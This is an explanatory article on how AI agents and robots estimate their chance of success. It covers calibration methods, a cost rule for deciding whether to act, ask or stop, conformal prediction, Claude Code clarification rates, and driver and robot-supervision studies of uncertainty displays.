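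Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) avoids repeated runs by learning from past ones. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features from a run's token probabilities. The features describe the opening and closing steps, the changes between steps, the variation within each step, and the length of the run. HTC takes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability of success with the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling. The weights come from a few hundred runs that a judge model labelled as successes or failures. The judge agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time.

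On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, HTC had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for verbalised confidence. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, HTC had a much lower ECE than verbalised confidence (0.03 compared with 0.66) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.64 compared with 0.61). HTC had probably learned mainly that the agents usually fail on this exam.

HTC didn't always transfer well to new tasks. A version trained on short factual questions worked well on similar questions, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.30, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues then trained HTC on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. This version was better calibrated than one trained on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14) but ranked runs less well (0.65 against 0.69).

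These agents used tools, but most of the benchmarks require an answer rather than a change to a system. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tested HTC on shell commands, database queries and Python programs, with three small models and at most ten turns. HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, usually well above that of average token probability. Methods that use the models' hidden states did better than HTC in all nine combinations of model and task.

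HTC needs token probabilities and labelled runs, which users of a closed model may not have. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of a single run. A language model splits the claim that the task succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It then looks for evidence for or against each claim and notes where the agent never checked. A model estimates the chance that each claim is true, and the product of these chances is the estimated chance that the task succeeded.

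This method had a lower calibration error and Brier score than the alternatives on all three benchmarks, which covered software repair, office work and other long tasks. The runs were by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, and the best version of the method cost $0.04 to $0.07 per estimate. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent. Six claims at 90% give 53%, but if the claims tend to be true or false together, the chance that all six are true is higher. Since models' estimates are usually too high, some of the improvement may come from multiplication lowering them. A user can at least see which claim is responsible for a low estimate.

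### Doubt that checking can remove

Suppose the agent deleting old log files estimates a 90% chance that the folder is where it expects, a 70% chance that "old" means older than thirty days, and a 98% chance that the connection holds until the deletion is finished. If these are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the chance of success is 62%. The agent can safely list the folder's contents first, and if the folder is there, the chance rises to 69%. If the user then confirms the meaning of "old", it rises to 98%. No check beforehand can remove the remaining 2% risk that the connection drops, but the agent can check afterwards and finish an interrupted deletion.

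A single percentage doesn't show which of these doubts is responsible. Lin and colleagues match each source of doubt to a response. An agent can ask the user about an ambiguous request, look up a missing fact, repeat a query to an unreliable tool, or return to an earlier step and make a new plan. The boundaries aren't sharp. For example, a tool's random errors come from the environment, but comparing several results can reduce the doubt they cause.

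Most ways of combining uncertainty over steps, such as averaging, treat a question to the user like any other action, even though the reply may settle the main doubt. Oh and colleagues tracked the average uncertainty of an agent's actions in simulated customer service and found that it barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. On the telecoms tasks, it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

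High uncertainty about a step can also be harmless. An agent that could equally well look up a booking or ask for the customer's name has two good options, but its probabilities look much the same as if it didn't know what to do. Uncertainty about what the user will say is even harder to estimate. In one test, a second language model played the user, and the agent's model gave the user's messages very different probabilities than the second model did.

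Testing better methods would require knowing which steps went wrong and why, but only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues examined evaluate every turn.

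## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

The agent in the log-file example had about a 67% chance of deleting the right files. Whether it should run the command, ask the user what "old" means or stop depends on how much harm a wrong deletion would do and how much trouble a question would be.

### The cost rule

Suppose that asking costs $C$ and always leads to the right action, while a failed action costs $L$. Any common unit will do, for example minutes of the user's time. If the chance of success is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Acting is therefore cheaper than asking when

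$$(1-p)L < C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If a question takes one minute and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, the agent should act without asking only when its chance of success is above 90%. If a mistake takes 1,000 minutes to fix, or about two working days, the threshold is 99.9%. The log-file agent has a 67% chance of success, so it should act without asking only if a wrong deletion would take less than about three minutes to fix.

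No single threshold for acting without asking suits every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A threshold strict enough for those few would make agents ask needless questions about many of the others.

In practice, an answer from the user doesn't guarantee success. If $r$ is the chance of success after asking, the expected loss from asking is $C + (1-r)L$, and the agent should act without asking when $p > r - C/L$. If a task is too hard for the agent, asking wastes time because it won't raise the chance of success.

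The agent can also stop and leave the job to the user, with a loss of $S$. Suppose a question takes the log-file user one minute and raises the chance of success from 67% to 95%, and deleting the files by hand would take 15 minutes. The table gives the expected loss for each option in minutes.

| Cost of a wrong deletion | Act | Ask, then act | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 15 | Act |
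| 100 | 33 | 6 | 15 | Ask |
| 1,000 | 330 | 51 | 15 | Stop |

The downsides of each choice are harder to estimate than the table suggests. A question is a minor interruption while the user is watching, but one asked half an hour into a run may go unanswered until the user returns. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues criticise fixed confidence thresholds for needing to be tuned for each task, and other methods for ignoring how much is at stake. They propose weighing the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort it demands of the user.

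### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose an agent states a 95% chance of success but is right only 80% of the time. If a mistake wastes ten minutes and asking takes one, the threshold for acting is 90%, so the agent acts. Its mistakes then waste an average of two minutes per action, twice as long as asking would take.

If a mistake wastes 100 minutes, the same overconfidence does no harm, because the stated 95% is below the 99% threshold and the agent asks anyway. An overconfident estimate leads to the wrong choice only when the threshold lies between the true chance and the stated one. In this example, that happens when a mistake wastes between 5 and 20 minutes.

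The range of mistakes for which an agent wrongly skips a question widens quickly as its estimates get worse. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 99% chance of solving coding tasks, on average, but solved only 22%. An agent that always stated 99% and succeeded 22% of the time would wrongly skip the question whenever a mistake would waste between 1.3 and 100 minutes, assuming a question would have helped.

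Very high thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions, a team would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. For rare and irreversible actions, always asking is probably more sensible than trusting an estimate of 99.95%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set a threshold without calibrated estimates. It is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a short list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

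The language model PaLM-2L wrote four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software added a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then had to pick a letter, and its probability for each letter became that option's score. Scoring a single letter avoids penalising steps that take more words to describe.

The researchers then collected calibration examples, which are situations where the right option is known. For example $i$, let $f_i$ be the score that the model gave to the right option. The nonconformity score

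$$\kappa_i = 1 - f_i$$

is high when the model gave the right option little probability. With $N$ examples and an allowed error rate $\epsilon$, one sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $\hat{q}$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

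With 99 examples and an allowed error of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose there are four options and the 90th smallest nonconformity score is 0.75. The robot then keeps options with a score of at least 0.25.

| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | Yes |
| Move the plastic bowl to the sink | 0.15 | No |
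| An option not listed here | 0.06 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the scores had been 0.86, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03, only the first option would have remained and the robot would have acted.

The method works because a new situation resembles the calibration examples. If all 100 cases come from the same source, the new one's nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. There is then at least a 90% chance that its score is no higher than $\hat{q}$, in which case the right option stays on the list.

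This argument doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. If a model often gives the right option a low score, $\hat{q}$ rises, more options stay on the list and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for. It still met the target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

A low allowed error requires many examples. With 99 examples and an allowed error of 0.1%, $k$ would be 100, but there is no 100th score, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. A usable threshold would require at least 999 examples. Very high success rates are therefore still difficult to check with conformal prediction.

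The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 examples, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold stricter, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

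For tasks with several steps, calibration used whole sequences. Each sequence's score was the lowest score the model gave to the right option at any step. If that option stays on the list, so do the right options at all the other steps. The method therefore covers the whole task without multiplying estimates for each step or assuming the steps are independent.

### How the robots performed

Ren and colleagues tested the method with a mobile robot in an office kitchen and with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a user's preferences. They compared it with a simpler rule that kept the highest-scoring options until their probabilities added up to a chosen total. They tuned this total so both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

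| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, target 85% | Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, target 75% | Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Asking for help raised the success rate a lot, and conformal prediction needed fewer questions than the simpler rule. The sorting robot still asked in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with ordinary instructions would probably ask less.

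The kitchen robot met its 85% target for choosing plans but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the model's input text describes the objects correctly and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen step. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples. The last assumption fails easily for software agents, for example when a company adds a tool or new users phrase requests differently.

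A robot with a 90% target can also be wrong in more than 10% of the actions it takes without asking. Suppose it asks in 67 of 100 cases and acts alone in the other 33. The guarantee allows ten failures, and if all ten are among those 33, about 30% of its unaided actions are wrong. A team that cares mainly about unaided mistakes should measure the rate of those mistakes separately.

The guarantee also counts every failure equally. If the right option isn't on the list when the robot asks, the person can halt the robot, and this counts as a failure even though nothing has broken. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same, whereas the cost rule would treat the two very differently.

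Ren and colleagues suggested extending the method to account for errors in the robot's perception and in people's answers. They also suggested combining it with open-ended questions chosen to remove as much uncertainty as possible about what the user wants. Research on software agents has since focused on choosing such questions.

### Choosing what to ask

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the action enough to justify the interruption. Suppose the banking agent thinks there is a 60% chance that "Anna" means Anna Berg, and a 95% chance that the amount is 50 euros. If the two are independent, the transfer has a 57% chance of being right. Suppose also that a wrong transfer takes 30 minutes to sort out, each question takes one minute, and each answer removes all doubt about the detail in question.

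| Questions | Chance the transfer is right | Expected cost of mistakes | Cost of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 12.9 | 0 | 12.9 |
| Amount only | 60% | 12.0 | 1 | 13.0 |
| Recipient only | 95% | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both | 100% | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |

The agent should ask about the recipient first. Asking only about the amount isn't worthwhile, because it takes one minute and saves 0.9. Once the agent knows the recipient, the same question saves 1.5 minutes, because only the amount can still be wrong. An agent that judges each question separately would skip the one about the amount.

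Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, build an agent on this kind of calculation. The agent represents its uncertainty over possible tools and arguments and chooses questions by their expected value of perfect information. This is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it learned the true value before acting. A separate penalty discourages redundant questions.

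The published version of *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* reports that the agent's coverage of ambiguous tasks was 7% to 39% higher than that of strong alternatives, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions. This suggests that the agent chose its questions better, rather than just becoming more cautious. The researchers also used the same uncertainty as a training signal for smaller models. This raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% on When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to call a tool, ask or decline.

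A related measure is information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the user's goal $g$:

$$\text{IG}(q) = H(g) - \sum_a \Pr(a)\,H(g \mid a)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a$ runs over the possible answers. Asking for the recipient has an information gain of 0.67. But suppose the agent is also evenly split between two wordings for the note on the payment. Asking about the note would have a slightly higher gain, 0.69, although the wording matters little. Information gain doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be, so an agent that used it alone could ask precise but pointless questions.

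*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that partly guards against this. The agent is meant to ask only when a question should both reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the tool calls that follow. According to the paper, models are poor at asking partly because their training examples tend to reward questions that sound fluent, regardless of how much uncertainty the answers would remove.

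The agent also has to recognise which doubts only the user can settle, such as what "old" means in the log-file request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to judge separately how confident it is in its action and how uncertain the request is. Agents prompted this way asked for clarification more effectively than those using existing approaches, on several benchmarks and with several models. Because the method relies on prompting, it should also work with closed models.

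*Ask or Assume?* tests coding agents on a version of SWE-bench Verified whose task descriptions leave out necessary information. Developers would normally ask a colleague about such gaps, but coding agents are mostly optimised to work without help. The paper proposes a system in which one part looks for missing information while another writes the code. This seems sensible, because an agent writing a patch can easily fill a gap with a guess.

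An agent will find it harder to work out what to ask about a coding request than about a bank transfer, because no form lists the uncertain arguments. It could sample several programs and look for an input for which they produce different outputs. For the request to remove duplicates, the agent could ask whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A user can answer that in seconds without reading any code. Like other methods based on agreement, this one misses any assumption that all the programs share.

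### How often Claude Code asks

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The share of turns in which Claude Code asked for clarification was more than twice as high on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

The study also found that Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it on the most complex tasks (16.4% of turns versus 7.1%), according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary by the software company Cosmic. "More than twice as often" therefore describes both this comparison and the earlier one, but they are separate findings.

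Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

Another explanation is that complex tasks involve longer turns. If an agent had a 1% chance of asking before every action, however uncertain it was, it would ask in about 5% of turns with five actions and 18% of turns with twenty. To show that an agent asks when it is unsure, a study would have to compare the moments when it asked with similar moments when it didn't, and check whether it would have made a mistake without asking.

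Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping into groups. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply missing technical details | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
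| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were mainly about an unclear request, although many of the choices between approaches probably also depended on unstated preferences. A request for a password is weak evidence of uncertainty, since the agent can't continue without it. Users most often interrupted to supply information that the agent lacked, and a well-chosen question from the agent might have prevented some of these interruptions.

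Experienced users interrupted more often and approved fewer actions individually. Users with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

These figures suggest that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action beforehand. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people discovering that they can change this.

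### A much lower rate in SWE-chat

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found far fewer questions. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had chosen to log their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, which made up about 69% of the data, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. The researchers concluded that agents rarely signal uncertainty.

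They noted that this was much lower than Anthropic's figure but didn't explain the difference. Part of the difference must be because the 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks, whereas the 3% covers all tasks.

The two studies probably also counted questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of AskUserQuestion, Claude Code's tool for showing the user a question with a set of answers. If so, an agent that ended an ordinary message with "Should I update the tests too?" would not count as asking. Anthropic used a model to read the surrounding session and identify why the agent stopped, so its results can include questions in plain text. The 3% is also weak evidence that agents rarely express doubt, since an agent can write "I haven't tested this" without asking anything.

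The users also differ. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own project. The SWE-chat sessions ran from January to September 2026, while Anthropic's data came from late 2025 and early 2026.

SWE-chat shows a similar pattern across kinds of work. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. But the turns for writing or changing code were also longer, averaging 6.3 minutes versus 3.5. Agents therefore asked about 2.5 times as often per turn in that work, but only about 1.4 times as often per minute. Turn length accounts for much of this difference, and it may account for part of the difference Anthropic found.

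Users in SWE-chat interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts. A language model labeled these responses and agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was a complaint or correction, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, users corrected the agent far more often than it asked them questions.

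This doesn't establish that the agents should have asked much more. Some of the corrections came from users who had changed their minds, which no earlier question could have prevented. Suppose a question takes a minute and raises the chance that the user accepts the result from 54% to 64%. If a correction takes five minutes, the question saves only half a minute on average, which is less time than it takes. In most coding work, a user can easily discard a bad attempt, so the cost rule favours acting even with fairly modest confidence.

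The timing of interruptions suggests that an agent could ask a question with little disruption when it finishes planning. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last thing the agent did was leave its planning mode, although this step made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Users often stepped in when the plan was complete and the agent hadn't yet changed any code.

Mistakes also do more harm than users' corrections show. When agents wrote more than 99% of the code in a session, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects and tasks may have differed too, and a single rule about software build settings produced a third of the scanner's warnings. But users don't correct vulnerabilities they don't notice, so an agent that learned $L$ only from their complaints would set it too low and ask too seldom.

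## What drivers do when a car shows its uncertainty

An agent that carries on without asking can still show how uncertain it is, so that its user can step in. Researchers can test directly whether users do this in driving simulators, because the uncertainty is about the car's own next actions and they can measure when and how well a person takes over. Most of the studies concern conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself and the person may do something else but must take over when the car requests it. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) warn in *Automation transparency* that people who trust such a car too much lose track of the traffic and then take over badly in an emergency.

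### Two studies from 2013

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated car in snow (*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, 2013). One group saw a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself, drawn as seven bars in the instrument panel, and the other group did not. According to Kunze and colleagues' summary, drivers with the display spent longer looking away from the road but took over faster when they had to.

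The display also lowered drivers' trust in the car, according to Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*. Helldin and colleagues argued that this trust was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched what the car could do. Lower average trust is weak evidence for that, because the average would also fall if drivers trusted the car a little less in all weathers.

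In *Improving the Driver Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a simpler signal, a schematic face that looked unsure and appeared only in unclear situations. They compared drivers who saw the face with drivers who didn't, under high and low reliability. All the drivers also worked on a secondary task. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the face had a longer time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit the obstacle if nothing changed. In this study the signal raised trust. Drivers handled failures better in both experiments even though their trust moved in opposite directions, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

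### Several levels of uncertainty

Kunze and colleagues tested a finer display in a study of 34 drivers, half of whom saw it. The display showed a stylised heartbeat and a heart rate, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90. Fog scatters the laser pulses that some automated cars use to detect their surroundings. The display also turned red for half a second whenever the heart rate rose.

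Each person spent 20 minutes on a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour while solving visual search puzzles on a tablet. The car then approached a stopped vehicle in thick fog and, seven seconds before impact, signalled the driver to take over. Another car was passing on the right, so a driver who swerved without looking could hit it.

| Measure | With the display | Without it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
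| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.77 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 0.96 |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | Not significant |
| Effort, as rated by drivers (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.49 |

The effect sizes are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations. The one for effort is calculated from the reported averages and spreads. An effect of 0.77 means the average driver with the display kept a longer time to collision than about 78% of drivers without it. With only 17 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5.

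The display had its largest effect on effort. Drivers disliked having to keep checking it, and they spent about 12% of their looking time on it before the takeover. They also solved fewer puzzles than the other group, even in clear weather, when the display showed nothing to worry about. This is a real drawback, because much of the point of a self-driving car is being able to do something else.

Drivers with the display also reported less trust as the fog thickened, whereas the other drivers' trust hardly changed, although they could see the fog too. This adjustment to conditions is better evidence of calibration than lower average trust.

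### Attention before the failure

Kunze and colleagues explain these results by linking trust to attention. The display changes how much people trust the car at a given moment, and that trust affects where they look. People who have been watching the road already know where the other cars are when the failure comes. The red flash can also draw people's eyes involuntarily.

The gaze data fit this account. When the fog set in, drivers with the display shifted about 22% of their looking time from the tablet to the road, while the others didn't significantly change where they looked. The researchers also froze the simulation without warning and asked questions about the traffic. Drivers with the display answered 46 of 68 correctly, and the others 33 of 68. Both groups took about the same time to touch the controls, but those with the display steered less abruptly, which is consistent with their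 being better prepared rather than quicker to react.

It is less clear how much of this came from the information itself. A panel that flashed red for no reason shortly before the failure might also have made people look up, and the experiment did not include one for comparison. Everyone also encountered the fog in the same order.

A much larger study found that an uncertainty display alone can fail to shift attention. Gerber and colleagues had 215 people watch entertaining videos on a head-up display, which appears in the driver's view of the road. One group saw only the video. A second group also saw coloured bars beside the video that grew and turned from green to red as the car became less certain. For a third, the message "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

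People monitored the road less well with the bars than with the video alone, possibly because they used the bars as a substitute for watching the road. Interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road, and this worked better still when the bars gave them advance notice. Helldin's drivers also looked away more, but they took over faster, so less monitoring isn't necessarily less safe. Gerber and colleagues analysed gaze and usability, not the quality of takeovers.

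A display's design may also reduce the effort it demands. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis (Kunze, 2019), compared the heartbeat display with one that people could notice without looking straight at it. The new display needed fewer glances and less effort, and it kept the benefits for driving and trust.

*Effects of user interfaces on take-over performance*, a review of advanced car interfaces in general, found mostly positive effects. Some studies showed no significant benefit, and a few showed harmful effects, perhaps because drivers had too much information. Similar designs sometimes helped in one study and did harm in another, so the 2013 and 2019 results shouldn't be taken as typical of every uncertainty display.

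### False alarms and slower decisions

A warning loses its value if it is usually wrong. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016), 34 people drove for 32 minutes through 16 stretches of road where the car might drift out of its lane. The car notified drivers when its confidence dropped. The researchers varied how often a real failure followed a notice, whether drivers could see why the car drifted, and whether it drifted towards traffic or a wide shoulder.

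Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift when few notices came true and the cause was hard to see, and some of them also responded later. Fewer responses were delayed when every notice came true. The researchers discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding an alarm that is often false. Only about four people experienced each of the eight combinations of conditions, so this evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

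Drivers in all conditions rated the notices useful and acceptable, even those whose notices were mostly false. This is a reason for caution about *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025), an online study in which 60 people gave higher ratings for preparedness and notice time when an alert about uncertainty came before the takeover request. Those ratings don't show whether they would have driven better. (Lars Kunze is a different researcher from the Alexander Kunze who tested the heartbeat.)

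Showing confidence can also slow people down. Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022), in *Can you rely on me?*, tested 49 drivers in a simulated car that could not predict with certainty what a pedestrian would do. Drivers could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer to do so when the car displayed a confidence value with its intended decision, and longest when that value was low. They also trusted this version of the car less, and found it less usable, than one without the value.

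This situation resembles a user judging an agent's proposed action more closely than an emergency takeover does. A slow decision is dangerous near a pedestrian, but someone reviewing a database command can take an extra minute and might use it to find a mistake. The extra time alone doesn't establish that the person decided better.

### Robots that report their confidence

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. Participants could switch between steering by hand and letting the robot drive, or abort the mission. The penalty was five points for losing the robot in a crater, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each move by hand, so people had a reason to take over only when they doubted the robot.

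Before some missions, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, these reports came from 100 simulated runs of the route. For another, they were random. The researchers measured who did the driving as

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

where the two values of $a$ count the moves that each made. If the robot made 30 moves and the person 10, the result is 0.5. It would be 1 if the person never took over and −1 if the robot never drove.

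Teams lost the robot less often with accurate reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues give the strength of this association as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their test statistic and 904 missions imply about 0.15. People also aborted more missions when they had a report, so some of the avoided losses were probably aborted missions. The researchers conclude that the reports brought people's reliance on the robot closer to its actual ability. People's stated trust didn't rise significantly.

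*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises related experiments in which people supervised a simulated delivery robot. Those who received the robot's confidence reports completed more deliveries on average and trusted it only slightly more. In a later project, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the robot updates its confidence when something unexpected happens during the task. The use of this method with a human supervisor is so far only a proof of concept.

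A robot can also show its estimate of what a person wants. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm that estimated which object its user wanted to reach. A display showed the probability of each object as a percentage. With the display on, the 25 people in an online version were more willing to let the robot continue by itself, and the 10 people who used a real arm gave fewer joystick commands. The online effect was about 0.85 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test. The test for the real arm treated 30 interactions by 10 people as independent, which probably makes that result look more certain than it is.

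Hoegerman and colleagues also conclude that people intervened more when the robot had guessed wrong. If so, the display let people save their effort for the cases that needed it, rather than simply making them passive.

When a robot attempts a new task, a user may have only a forecast of how likely it is to succeed. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and showed them estimates of how often a robot would succeed, such as "20% of the time", before videos of household robots at work. People reported more trust and confidence when the success rate was higher. They also valued descriptions of how the robot might fail, such as picking up the wrong object. Participants watched videos and gave ratings, so the study can't show whether a low estimate would make someone stand closer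 to the robot or stop it.

### How far this applies to software agents

The displays in these experiments used much better information than most agents can offer. Kunze and colleagues set the displayed heart rate directly from the visibility, and Conlon's robot could simulate its route in advance. Sheidlower and colleagues took real success rates from published tests and presented them as the robot's estimates. Coding agents tend to be overconfident, and the chance of success they estimate is often barely higher when they succeed than when they fail.

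The "cry wolf" effect could therefore be a serious problem. In Ye and colleagues' hardest tool-calling tests, if a system had put warnings on the least certain 30% of outputs instead of withholding them, nearly two in three warnings would have been false alarms.

False alarms also become a larger share of warnings as agents improve. Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones. If 20% of an agent's actions are wrong, 82% of the flags point to a real mistake. If only 2% are wrong, that share falls to 27% with the same detector.

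Drivers could also see the stopped vehicle once they looked up. Many errors by software agents have no visible sign, so a user who pays closer attention may still find nothing wrong. In Tijerina's study, drivers took over early least often when the cause of the drift was hidden and the warnings were unreliable, which is probably the more common situation for someone supervising an agent.

A driver who notices the danger knows roughly what to do, but a user told that a patch has a 60% chance of working doesn't know which line to change. Even a well-calibrated warning may not show when stepping in would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that agents can face the same risk of failure in two situations even though intervening would help in only one. The robot arm's percentages are more useful here because each one refers to a possible goal. An agent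 could likewise show a 70% chance that "old" means older than thirty days and a 30% chance that it means older than the last release, and the user could correct it at once.

A car at 70 miles per hour has to regain the driver's attention within seconds, but an agent can usually pause before an action such as deleting a folder until its user comes back. That makes Gerber's interruptions a more promising model than the coloured bars, especially for a developer who has turned to other work while the agent runs. The simulator sessions lasted less than an hour, though, and Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking a display over longer use if the system rarely failed.

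## Highlighting the doubtful parts of generated code

A coding tool can colour the parts of a patch that are most likely to be wrong, much as a spell checker underlines words, instead of giving one percentage for the whole patch. OpenAI's online playground could already colour tokens with a low generation probability when Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether such highlights help. They knew of no earlier experiment that had tested this. They also tried highlighting the tokens that other programmers had changed.

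### Two ways of choosing what to highlight

In June 2022, the researchers had OpenAI's Codex model write one Python solution to each of three easy exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. All three solutions were faulty.

- Ugly Number: the program should check whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex's logic was mostly right, but the code contained syntax that Python doesn't accept and had the wrong function name.
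- Most Common Word: the program should find the most frequent word in a text, ignoring a list of banned words. The solution had two small errors.
- Base 7: the program should write a number in base 7. The solution added an extra zero to every answer.

The first kind of highlight marked every token with a generation probability below 0.694. A low probability doesn't always indicate an error, and many of the marks fell on comparison operators, new variable names, and words that begin a new stretch of code, such as "class", "if" and "return". In Ugly Number, these highlights missed the invalid keyword "end" and the wrong function name but marked "def", which was correct.

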